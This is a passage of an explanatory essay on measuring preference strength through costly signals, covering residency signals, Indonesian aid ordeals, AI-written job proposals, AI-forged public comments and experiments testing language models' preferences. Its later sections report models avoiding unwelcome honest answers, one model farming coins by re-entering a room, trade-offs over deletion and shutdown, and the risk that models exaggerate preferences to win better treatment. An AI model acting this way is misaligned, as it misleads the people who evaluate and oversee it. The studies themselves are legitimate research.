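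American medical graduates use signals when they apply for residencies, the hospital posts where they train in a specialty. In 2021, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) became the first specialty to try them, giving each applicant five. Pletcher, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Interview Invitations for Otolaryngology Residency Positions Across Demographic Groups*, analyzed 548 applicants and 85 programs. Programs offered interviews to 48% of the applicants who had signaled them, compared with 10% of those who hadn't.

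Much of that difference might have existed without signals, because applicants probably signal programs that suit them. For a fairer comparison, a survey asked applicants which program they would have signaled if they'd had one more signal. They received interviews from 58% of the programs they signaled and 23% of these next choices. The gap is still large, though applicants may have had better prospects at their first five choices, and only 42% of applicants answered the survey.

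The number of signals each applicant has changes what each signal means. Orthopaedic surgery gave each applicant 30. *The Value of Signaling an Orthopaedic Surgery Program* (Sorenson, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed programs about the results.

| | Otolaryngology, 5 signals | Orthopaedic surgery, 30 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per program | 376 | 727 |
| Average signals per program | 27 | 261 |
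| Interview rate with a signal | 48% | 24% |
| Interview rate without a signal | 10% | 0.9% |

The specialties differ in other ways, and fewer than half of the orthopaedic programs responded. But 56% of those that answered the question said they interviewed only applicants who had signaled them. When applicants had five signals, a signal singled out a small group who were especially interested in a program, but with 30 it was close to an entry requirement.

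Hatley, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, make the same point about otolaryngology, which raised its limit to 25 signals per applicant in 2024. They explain that each signal now shows less interest, while not receiving one is more likely to suggest a lack of interest. A program that needs to know which applicants want it most would therefore learn more if each applicant had only a few signals. Some specialties now combine a few strong signals with many weaker ones. Dermatology gives applicants 3 gold signals and 25 silver ones, according to *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape*.

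A larger allowance of signals seems to reduce wasted applications. Urology increased its signals from 5 to 30. Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Society of Academic Urology*, report that applications per person then fell from 67.5 in 2024 to 44.1 in 2026, while interview offers stayed at about 14. In otolaryngology, which allowed only five signals, applications rose from 68.8 to 72.8 per person in the first year. These are comparisons over time, so other changes in the application process may have contributed.

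Signals may also weaken the advantage of applicants who can afford more expensive displays of interest. Hatley and colleagues describe away rotations, in which students spend time working at another hospital, as the main way to show interest before signals existed. A rotation costs about $1,500 on average and can cost as much as $5,500. After adjustment for other differences, students still have about ten times the odds of getting a place at a hospital where they did a rotation, but that advantage was 44% smaller in 2024 than before signaling began. Only 28% of applicants answered the survey. A rotation also lets a hospital see how well a student works, so the advantage doesn't measure the value of showing interest alone.

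Applicants with the same number of signals still don't have equal opportunities. *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* warns that applicants without good mentors may misjudge where they are competitive and waste their signals. In the first year of signaling in otolaryngology, 93% of applicants with an American MD used signals, compared with 46% of graduates of foreign medical schools. Pletcher and colleagues found that the benefit of signaling did not differ significantly for women or underrepresented minorities, but their estimates for minorities were imprecise.

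### Queues and journeys in Indonesia

An ordeal is a burden, such as a queue, a long journey or hard physical work, that people must bear to get something. The workshop's chore was an ordeal. Governments sometimes use ordeals to direct aid to the poor, on the theory that richer people won't find the benefit worth the trouble. The obvious objection is that ordeals are wasteful, because the hours people spend in a queue benefit nobody, whereas a payment goes to someone else.

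*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested a mild ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. The government was expanding a program that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. It couldn't easily observe how poor a family was, so it used a test of about 30 questions on things like the family's roof and whether they owned a motorbike. In half of the villages, officials visited families who seemed likely to qualify and automatically enrolled those who passed. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site and wait to take the test.

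Applying cost an average of about $1.70 in time and travel. Poor families were much more likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of household consumption, 61% of families applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile.

| | Automatic enrollment | Application required |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5% who received aid | 7% | 16% |
| Richer half who received aid | 2.5% | 1% |

Aid recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less than those in the other villages. Adjusting for location reduced that estimate to 11%, which was no longer statistically significant. A larger sample of recipients gave 18–19% with or without the adjustment, so the improvement in targeting is probably real.

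To test whether making it harder to apply would strengthen the effect, Alatas and colleagues randomly placed registration sites closer to some villages than to others. The close sites were 0.27 kilometers away on average, and the distant ones were 1.83 kilometers away. About 15% more families applied at the close sites, but the researchers found no sign that distance discouraged the rich more than the poor. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

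In theory, a longer journey can burden the poor more than the rich. Suppose a poor woman earns $1 an hour and walks, while a richer man earns $4 an hour and takes the bus. An extra two kilometers takes her half an hour, worth 50 cents in wages, and takes him six minutes, worth 40 cents. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the paper by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, adds that even when time is worth more money to the rich, losing it may reduce the well-being of the poor more.

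Alatas and colleagues conclude from a model of the families' decisions that richer families stayed away mostly because they expected to fail the test, so the journey itself probably didn't separate rich from poor. A family in the middle of the distribution had a 3.6% chance of getting aid if it applied, which made its expected payments over six years only about $28, before discounting for the delay.

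That is still well above $1.70. To match the number of families who stayed at home, the model includes an unmeasured reluctance to apply, equivalent to about $8 on average. This could be embarrassment or dislike of paperwork, but the experiment can't show what it was, or whether people elsewhere would feel it as strongly.

The small burden of applying still fell mostly on families who received no aid. Of 2,000 surveyed families in the application villages, 754 applied and only 73 received aid. About four in ten of the very poorest families didn't apply, and 84% of all the very poorest received no aid. Even so, Alatas and colleagues estimate that requiring applications reduced poverty by 29–41% more than automatic enrollment would have with the same budget, after counting what families spent on applying.

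The experiment screened for poverty rather than strength of desire, but the workshop organizer could also combine a small burden with an imperfect check. Suppose the chore is a burden of only 1, and the organizer then checks each applicant's past attendance. If strong wanters pass 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, then on average, after the chore, applying leaves a strong wanter 7 better off and a weak one 0.2 worse off. Without the check, the chore's burden would have to exceed 4 to keep weak wanters away. This only works if applicants know roughly how likely they are to pass. In Indonesia, facilitators held village meetings to explain who the program was for, and Alatas and colleagues consider those meetings an essential part of the procedure.

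## Checking a signal again after AI has made it cheap

Suppose the workshop organizer replaces the chore with a written page about why the applicant wants an evening slot. Writing the page is a burden of 6 for everyone. A slot is still worth 10 to a strong wanter and 4 to a weak one, so only strong wanters write. Then a chatbot cuts the burden to 0.5. Weak wanters now gain 3.5 by applying, so everyone sends a page and the organizer can no longer use the pages to tell strong wanters from weak ones.

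Asking for ten pages wouldn't help, because with a chatbot ten pages take hardly more effort than one. But if the burden had fallen only from 6 to 5, people with weak preferences would still have stayed away. So an observer needs to know whether faking is now worth the effort, not just that it has become easier.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best measurements of such a change come from Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyzes about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, comparing the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

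They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the worker had tailored it to the job. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. The site's records also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post, which was about a minute and a half on average before ChatGPT.

In that earlier period, the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when they spent more time on them. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of winning the job as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who won jobs with more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish with a five-star rating, partly because they had put in more effort. Employers didn't seem to pay extra for general qualities such as good English, which a worker can perfect once and reuse in every application.

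After ChatGPT, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only $15. Tailoring scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted five-star work. The time a worker spent on a proposal still did, but employers couldn't see it. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer were less tailored.

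### The simulated market without the signal

These observations don't show how the loss of the signal alone changed who got hired, because AI may also have changed the jobs and the workers' productivity. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model based on Spence's, in which abler workers find it less costly to put effort into an application. The cost of effort $e$ to a worker of ability $a$ is

$$C(e;a) = \frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}$$

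An effort of 2 costs a worker with $a = 0$ two units, but a worker with $a = 1$ only about 0.7. More able workers therefore put in more effort and write more tailored proposals on average. Employers infer ability from the tailoring and weigh that ability against the price.

Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so employers saw only prices and facts such as a worker's country and reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were hardly affected overall, because they paid less for the less able workers.

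However, the model estimates ability only indirectly, from the time workers spent on applications, given what they bid. If some workers spent longer because they were unusually keen, and their bids didn't reflect this, the model would count their keenness as ability. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave it some weight.

### What employers did next

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of Freelancer.com's AI writing tool on April 19, 2023. The tool produced a tailored letter with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and they all gained access on the same day, so the researchers compared how results changed for workers with and without access. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, and the comparison relies on its effects having settled before the tool launched.

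The data cover 5.8 million applications over eight months. Using the tool raised tailoring, measured by shared keywords, by 1.3 standard deviations. Access most helped workers who had previously sent generic letters, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants.

After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private chats started by the employer) fell by 52%, and tailoring no longer predicted job offers. The correlation with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters written without it, so people who wrote their own letters probably lost some of the benefit of tailoring too. Employers who had hired on the site before reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers by just over a quarter.

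Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, although the link with offers didn't change significantly. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed.

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The value of more tailoring fell from $26 to $15 | Estimated from real hiring decisions |
| The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% | Estimated from real callbacks |
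| The link between reputation and callbacks rose by 22% | Estimated from real callbacks |
| Employers hired the ablest fifth 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often | Simulated |
| Wages fell by 5% | Simulated; no change in the real market in the first months |

The stable hiring rate is consistent with the simulation, which predicted only a small fall. The stable wages fit it less well, perhaps because real employers still had part of the old signal. But work histories probably make up for only some of the loss. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, reputation, country and time of application together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers have no history to show, and most workers in both periods they studied had never won a job on the site.

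Both studies cover AI tools from 2023 and 2024. Current models write much better, so a tailored letter is probably even weaker evidence today.

### Being good at a job and wanting it

A tailored proposal could show that a worker was capable, that they wanted this particular job, or both. Neither study separates these explanations. A five-star record can replace some of the evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that a worker wants this job more than other jobs.

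The price a worker asks for is a closer measure of how much they want the job. In Galdin and Silbert's model, each worker has a lowest price at which the job is worth doing, which is lower for keener workers. For more than a quarter of workers this price was negative, meaning they would have paid to get the job, probably because a completed job builds their reputation. A worker may therefore ask for a low price because they want a good review. They may also do so because they badly need money.

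Limits on applications could help too, like the limited signals for new economists and doctors. Free members of Freelancer.com get 6 applications a month, so each one uses a sixth of their supply. A plan with 100 applications costs $8.95, or about 9 cents each. But employers can't see which plan a worker has, so they can't tell a carefully chosen application from one of a hundred.

Time spent editing may also reflect how much a worker wants the job. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the extra editing may not have caused the increase. Workers may edit more when a job suits them or when they really want it.

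Making writing easier can even improve communication when applicants have no reason to exaggerate. Galdin and Silbert suggest that in a less crowded market, workers could use AI to explain which kinds of jobs they want. As with Sally and Rayco, this shows which job suits someone, but not how much they want a job that many others also want.

### When officials count letters

Officials have used the effort of writing as a sign of how strongly people feel. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon says that public participation has always required some effort. If AI removes that effort, he asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

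Suppose 200 residents strongly oppose a new rule and 2,000 mildly oppose it. Writing a letter takes 3 units of effort, and having a say is worth 5 units to each strong opponent and 1 to each mild one, so only the strong opponents write and the council gets 200 letters. Then an advocacy site cuts the effort to 0.1 units, both groups write, and the council gets 2,200. All of the letters are honest and nobody's opinion has changed, but if the council still takes each letter as a sign of strong opposition, it will conclude that strong opposition has grown elevenfold.

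The new total could better measure how many people oppose the rule at all, but only if the tool reaches supporters and opponents equally. A campaign has no reason to help the other side use it.

The closest evidence on how AI affects public appeals comes from the petition site Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effects, drawing on a collection of 1.5 million petitions.

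With the tool available, the median petition grew from 110 words to 164, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most frequent. Independent raters thought the writing was better and more persuasive. But petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or receive a comment, and the results were similar for people who had written petitions both with and without access to the tool.

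Signers may care mostly about the cause, or the extra polish may no longer have impressed them. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It also found no increase in participation, so making appeals easier to write doesn't automatically produce many more of them. In the cases that have worried officials, organized campaigns collected or sent the messages.

### Comments that the named people deny sending

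In June 2025, the air quality agency for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments against the proposal through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing personalized letters to officials. The agency usually gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* report.

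Staff contacted roughly 175 of the named senders. Only five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. The replies are good evidence that some comments were false, but they are very little help in estimating how many. Even if the five had been a random sample, the false share could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If 4% of them had agreed to send a message, that would account for all 20,000 comments without any forgery. GovTech also reports that it is unclear how the campaign used AI.

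The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about costs. In March 2026, several state lawmakers called for an investigation, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the fees. "Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.

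In a similar case, an AI software company sent at least 85 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026). The *San Francisco Chronicle* found ten people who said they had not authorized the emails sent in their names. An opinion piece on ArcaMax describes similar denials after a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina.

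People can forge public comments without AI. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) recalls how public relations firms working for telecom companies flooded the US communications regulator with comments in the names of fake and dead people. AI makes it easier to word every letter differently, so officials can't rely on spotting identical copies. They may still notice similar content, as the Change.org results suggest.

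AI can also get the sender's opinion wrong. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) describes using an advocacy site to thank California's attorney general for trying to block a media merger. The site's AI turned her message into a request that he drop his opposition. The site also invited her to describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. Officials might take such personal details as a sign of strong feeling, but an AI tool can supply them too.

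### Knowing that AI wrote the message

Receivers may react differently to a message just because AI was involved. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment in the United States and Britain that tested for such a penalty. Participants named a political issue and then imagined that a campaign with the opposite view had contacted them about it. In one version, a human campaigner shared information and answered questions. In another, a chatbot did the same.

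This comparison can show whether people mind hearing from a machine, but not whether they think the campaign cares less because it made less effort, since either reaction would make the chatbot less welcome. To test how readers judge preference strength, researchers would tell all of them that AI had helped with a letter, but tell some that the sender accepted the first draft and others that she spent an hour correcting it.

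On Freelancer.com, nobody told employers which letters were written with AI. Employers gave less weight to tailoring in all letters, but especially in those written with the site's AI tool, perhaps because they recognized some of them. Labeling AI-written letters might therefore protect people who write their own.

One way to label text is a watermark, a slight bias in a model's choice of words that a detector can recognize. A post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page discusses Anthropic's watermark, announced in August 2026, and argues that the burden will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. A watermark also can't show how much someone cares, since a resident who feels strongly but struggles with written English may need AI more than a mildly annoyed neighbor does. And a dishonest campaign can avoid the watermark by using a model without one.

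### Replacements, and how to fake them

Employers already rely more on work histories, and Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs. The Southern California agency is considering checking that every commenter is human. Planning Magazine reports a suggestion to ask commenters for their ZIP codes or their stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly. These measures check different things, and people can still cheat on all of them.

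| Replacement | What it can show | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Work history | Past ability | Buy reviews, or do easy jobs at a loss |
| Low price | How little a worker would accept | Bid low, then ask for more once the work has started |
| Short paid trial | Ability on the job | Make an effort only during the trial, or get outside help |
| Time spent on an application | Effort | Leave the page open |
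| Proof of being human | That a person took part | Pay people to click |
| ZIP code or stated stake | A connection to the issue | Look up a ZIP code and invent a stake |
| Reply to a follow-up email | That the named person stands by the letter | Give an address that the campaign controls |
| Attending a meeting | Willingness to give up time | Pay people to attend |

Most of these checks don't measure preference strength. A check that commenters are human would have removed forged letters from the council's pile, but not the 2,000 letters from residents who hardly minded the rule. Attendance is better evidence of strength, but shift workers, caregivers and people with disabilities find it harder than commenting online.

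California has also changed the law. Under Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, AI systems don't count as persons or members of the public when people take part in government decisions. The governor approved it on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026), a site that tracks legislation. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, opponents object that the bill makes participation harder without doing much about fraud. The committee proposed an amendment to protect people's own use of AI. The amendment seems fair to people who need help with writing, but it means a resident who clicks once and one who writes for an hour both count as members of the public.

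An agency can check for forgery by calling a random sample of the named senders, which avoids burdening everyone. With 100 answers, it could estimate the share of letters that were forged to within about ten percentage points, if nearly everyone it called responded. It should look up the phone numbers itself, because a forger could supply false ones. The caller could also ask each person to give up something small, such as half an hour for an interview about the rule. People who sent a letter only because it took one click would probably decline more often, but a campaign that knew about the interviews could pay its supporters to accept.

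## Reading how strongly an AI system prefers something from what it gives up

Researchers now apply cost tests to AI systems. They offer a language model something it seems to favor, or threaten it with something it seems to avoid, and record what it gives up to get the first or escape the second. Preference strength, as defined at the start, describes behavior, so a test could measure it in a machine without settling whether the machine feels anything.

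The basic design comes from research on animals, such as experiments on how much cold an animal will tolerate to reach better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, turned it into a text game. The model's goal is to maximize points, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", which the prompt rates from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the 3 points when the rating was low and gave up a point when it was high. Four of the nine models switched in this way for pain or for a similar offer of pleasure. Since the points and the pain existed only in the prompt, it isn't obvious that the models gave up anything.

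### Four rooms and 200 coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a more elaborate test for three of Anthropic's Claude models. They first asked each model repeatedly what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often named subjects like consciousness and understanding. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each with 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favorite topics, and those in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism that belittled the model. After touring all four rooms, the model chose where to go and answered each letter it read.

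Each model had ten sessions in each of three versions of the experiment. In the first, it moved around freely. In the second, after reading four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room. Entry cost 20 coins for its favorite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room instead, with 2 for its favorite topics and 20 for criticism.

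| Share of letters read in the favorite room | Free | Rooms charge | Rooms pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

On average, Opus 4 read more letters in its favorite room than in any other, whatever the prices. Sonnet 4 still read slightly more letters in its favorite room when the rooms charged coins, but it read the most criticism when criticism paid best. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favorite to begin with. When the rooms paid, it repeatedly left and re-entered the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins per session.

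Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference could have pushed visits to the favorite room close to zero, so even a share of 25% suggests a strong preference. That depends on what a coin is worth to the model. Let $\lambda$ be that worth, and let $V_A$ and $V_D$ be the values of visiting the favorite room and the criticism room. When the rooms charge, the favorite room is the better choice if

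$$V_A - 20\lambda > V_D - 2\lambda, \quad \text{or} \quad V_A - V_D > 18\lambda$$

The condition is the same when the rooms pay coins, because choosing the favorite room then brings in 18 fewer. If $\lambda$ is zero, coins don't matter to the model, so paying 20 of them shows only which room it prefers, not how strongly.

Tagliabue and Dung share this doubt. They never told the models what the coins were for or gave them a reason to save or spend them. The session records strengthen the doubt. Opus 4 finished with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins in the eight sessions with a recorded balance, and Sonnet 3.7 kept 173 on average. A model also paid on entry rather than for each letter, so 20 coins bought access to all 20 letters on its favorite topics. Sonnet 4 often missed this and paid again.

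The coins also didn't have a stable value. The same gap of 18 coins hardly affected Sonnet 3.7 when the rooms charged coins, but roughly doubled the share of criticism it read when the rooms paid them. Perhaps the offer of a reward mattered more than the amount. The model could also earn unlimited coins through repeated visits, but could lose at most 200 to charges.

### Twenty models that had to do the work

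In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start on the one it chose, without using a made-up currency.

In one experiment, models chose between a list and one twice as long. Half of the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. At equal output lengths, models usually chose the shorter list more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This gap was wider in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among models that always reason before they answer and a statistically uncertain 0.58 among those that don't.

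A second experiment offered models a choice of two questions to answer. Most came from Quora, but the researchers devised some to fit essays the models had written when they could write about anything. Nearly every model favored the questions based on this free writing. Models tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments, as well as questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The third experiment used professional tasks, and models favored technical and scientific work over real estate. The researchers stopped this work early to save money, but the models didn't know that they would.

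Wang and colleagues measure preference strength by how far a model's choices are from a coin toss, after adjusting for any tendency to pick whichever option comes first or second. Strength in this sense rose with capability, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. More capable models also had more coherent preferences about questions, meaning that they less often chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. The evidence on coherence was weaker for professional tasks, where the trend mostly disappeared when the models that strongly favored one position were excluded.

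This measure shows how decisive a model is, not how much it would give up. Under the softmax rule from the coffee example, if one task is worth 0.5 more than another, a model with $\beta = 1$ picks it 62% of the time and a model with $\beta = 4$ picks it 88% of the time. The second model's preference looks stronger only because its choices are less random. Less randomness would also make its preferences more coherent, so both trends could appear even if capable models' preferences were no stronger than those of weaker models.

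### Trade-offs in system cards

Developers have started to include similar tests in their system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was more willing than earlier ones to trade helpfulness for changes aimed at its own welfare. In contrast, the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, the model more often put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances, and that it cited a benefit to the user in 73% of its choices.

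Being less helpful is more plausibly a sacrifice for a model than losing coins, because developers train models hard to be helpful. But a model that chooses to be less helpful in a hypothetical case gives nothing up unless someone acts on the choice. The difference between the two models may also come from how developers trained them to talk about themselves.

### Whether the price is a cost to the model

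A tester could check whether coins matter to a model by offering it two identical rooms at different prices. If the model chose both equally often, spending coins would not be a sacrifice for it. There is better evidence that points matter, since all nine models tested by Keeling and colleagues took the 3 points in all 50 trials when no pain or pleasure was attached. However, the prompt had told them to maximize points, so a model that gives up a point to avoid pain is also departing from an instruction. The level of pain at which it switches may therefore show how it weighs instructions against harm, not how much it wants to avoid pain.

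Even a consistent ranking may have little influence outside the test that produced it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted about 94% of its other choices. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition.

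Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one. They preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred work done under a plain instruction to try hard in 77% of its comparisons, so the models had room to improve. The models didn't ignore the promises either, because their work for a harmful cause was worse than their work with no cause attached. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but whatever the reason, their rankings didn't predict how much effort they would make.

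In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) changed a model's internal state instead of telling it what each choice would make it give up. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes passages about contentment or relief from passages about distress or dread. They then added this pattern or its opposite, a technique called steering, while the model processed descriptions of one of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7". Afterward, they turned the steering off and asked the model which place it wanted to continue in.

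In the strictest version, the visible text was identical every time, and only the model's stored computations differed. Five of the seven models still chose the positively steered place more often and the negatively steered place less often, so they were clearly responding to more than a number in a prompt. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

One of the models, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool that removed the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% under half-strength negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. But the model gave up nothing by using the tool, so these rates show what it tends to remove, not what it would give up to remove it. Berg and Kaiser mention a related experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues that comes closer to testing what a model would give up, because pressing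 a button removes a pain-related pattern but makes the model do worse at its task.

Another way to make a model give something up is to require work that it reliably avoids. Before entering its favorite room, a model might have to convert 10, 40 or 160 temperatures. The longest list it accepted would put a lower bound on how much it wanted to go in. Length alone might not make a task unwelcome, because among the models that always reason, the more capable ones tended to choose longer lists when the task was creative.

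### Changing the wording and the unit

If a test measures preference strength, the result shouldn't change much when the tester describes the same stakes differently. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, memory loss and human oversight, using five prompt formats. In some formats, the model chose between two outcomes. In others, Hung raised the intensity of an outcome until the model gave up points to avoid it, or asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

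Models ranked the outcomes differently, but 87.6% of the variation between them changed with the format. In simulated data where the format had no effect, the same calculation gave about 28% on average. Formats with nearly the same question produced closely matching rankings, but rankings from direct choices had no clear relation to rankings from rising intensity. Only the results about human oversight met the usual reliability standard for judging an individual case. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the test detected no stable difference between models.

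Hung's study was part of a short research sprint, and its main analysis left out three models, including Claude, because too many of their answers were missing or unusable. Hung also planned a test in which models would have to give something up through their behavior, but never ran it. The 87.6% therefore applies mostly to what models say in answer to prompts, and a test in which they actually give something up might do better.

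Other studies found similar problems. Keeling and colleagues described pain in words as well as numbers, and one model, Command R+, gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain. It may have reacted to the word "extremely". *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with threats such as deletion, shutdown and less computing power, and added an offer of free time. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and outcome showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid any risk of deletion but never to avoid shutdown. That looks more like a rule about the word "deletion" than a general preference to keep running, though a model may also interpret the two threats differently.

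Willingness to pay can also depend on the role a prompt assigns. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for various features. The estimates differed widely between models and rose sharply when the prompt described a taste for expensive options.

A tester should repeat the measurement with several wordings and at least two kinds of sacrifice. If a model agrees to do 40 temperature conversions to enter one room but only 10 to enter another, it should also give up more of something else for the first room, such as time on another task it favors.

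### The gaming problem

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have pointed out a deeper difficulty, known as the gaming problem. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people avoiding pain, fearing death and complaining about boring work. A model can reproduce those patterns whether or not it has the states that produce them in people. Keeling and colleagues, who include Birch, chose a trade-off test to avoid relying on what models report about themselves. But a model can also learn from text that people give up small gains to avoid severe pain.

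Safety training can also produce the choices that an extremely strong preference would. Claude 3 Opus avoided the pain at every level, probably because it was applying a safety rule. It often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", and explained that it wouldn't engage with self-harm even hypothetically.

Training to please people is another possible cause. Tagliabue and Dung reply that their letters came from supposedly different users with different interests, so a model had no single person to please. This weakens the objection, but Wang and colleagues' models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A tester who saw only which topics a model avoided could mistake this for a dislike of the topics.

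Wang and colleagues think training goals don't easily explain some of the preferences they found, since developers want models to do tedious work. The preferences might come from the human writing the models learned from first, but the researchers had no versions from before the later training to compare. Berg and Kaiser did have earlier versions of OLMo-2-32B. Steering had almost no effect on the model's choices at first, and the effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on which of two answers was better. Berg and Kaiser argue that this doesn't make the preference any less real, because animals also learn from rewards which states to seek and avoid.

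Tagliabue and Dung's main reply to the gaming problem is that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, they are probably measuring the same thing. For example, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named favorite topics and then spent more time on them when free to choose.

Agreement between stated and behavioral tests is good evidence that a model's preference is stable, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a stable preference or to give answers that depend on the format of the question. Suppose also that the tests would agree 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. If they agree, the tester should be 75% sure that the preference is stable. But the tests would also agree 90% of the time for a model that consistently imitates a lover of philosophy, so agreement can't distinguish imitation from a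 deeper preference.

Someone who only wants to predict what the model will do may not need to know whether its preference is real or a stable imitation, because both will lead to the same choices, at least in situations like those in the test.

### What a model could gain by seeming to care

Displays of preference are starting to affect how developers treat models. Hung notes that Anthropic lets some Claude models end distressing conversations and has promised to interview models before retiring them. If developers give more to models that seem to care more, a model could gain by exaggerating, just as the colleague could with the coffee allowance. Training could reinforce exaggeration that happened to work, even if the model never planned it.

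Training can also make models less willing to report their states. Tagliabue and Dung found that most commercial models they tried refused to answer questions about their own states, up to 80–100% of the time, and attributed this to training that discourages such answers. OLMo-2-32B sometimes wrote that it had no personal experiences in the same turn that it removed negative steering. As with the fruit seller, a tester should give more weight to behavior that goes against both training and self-interest than to behavior that either would favor.

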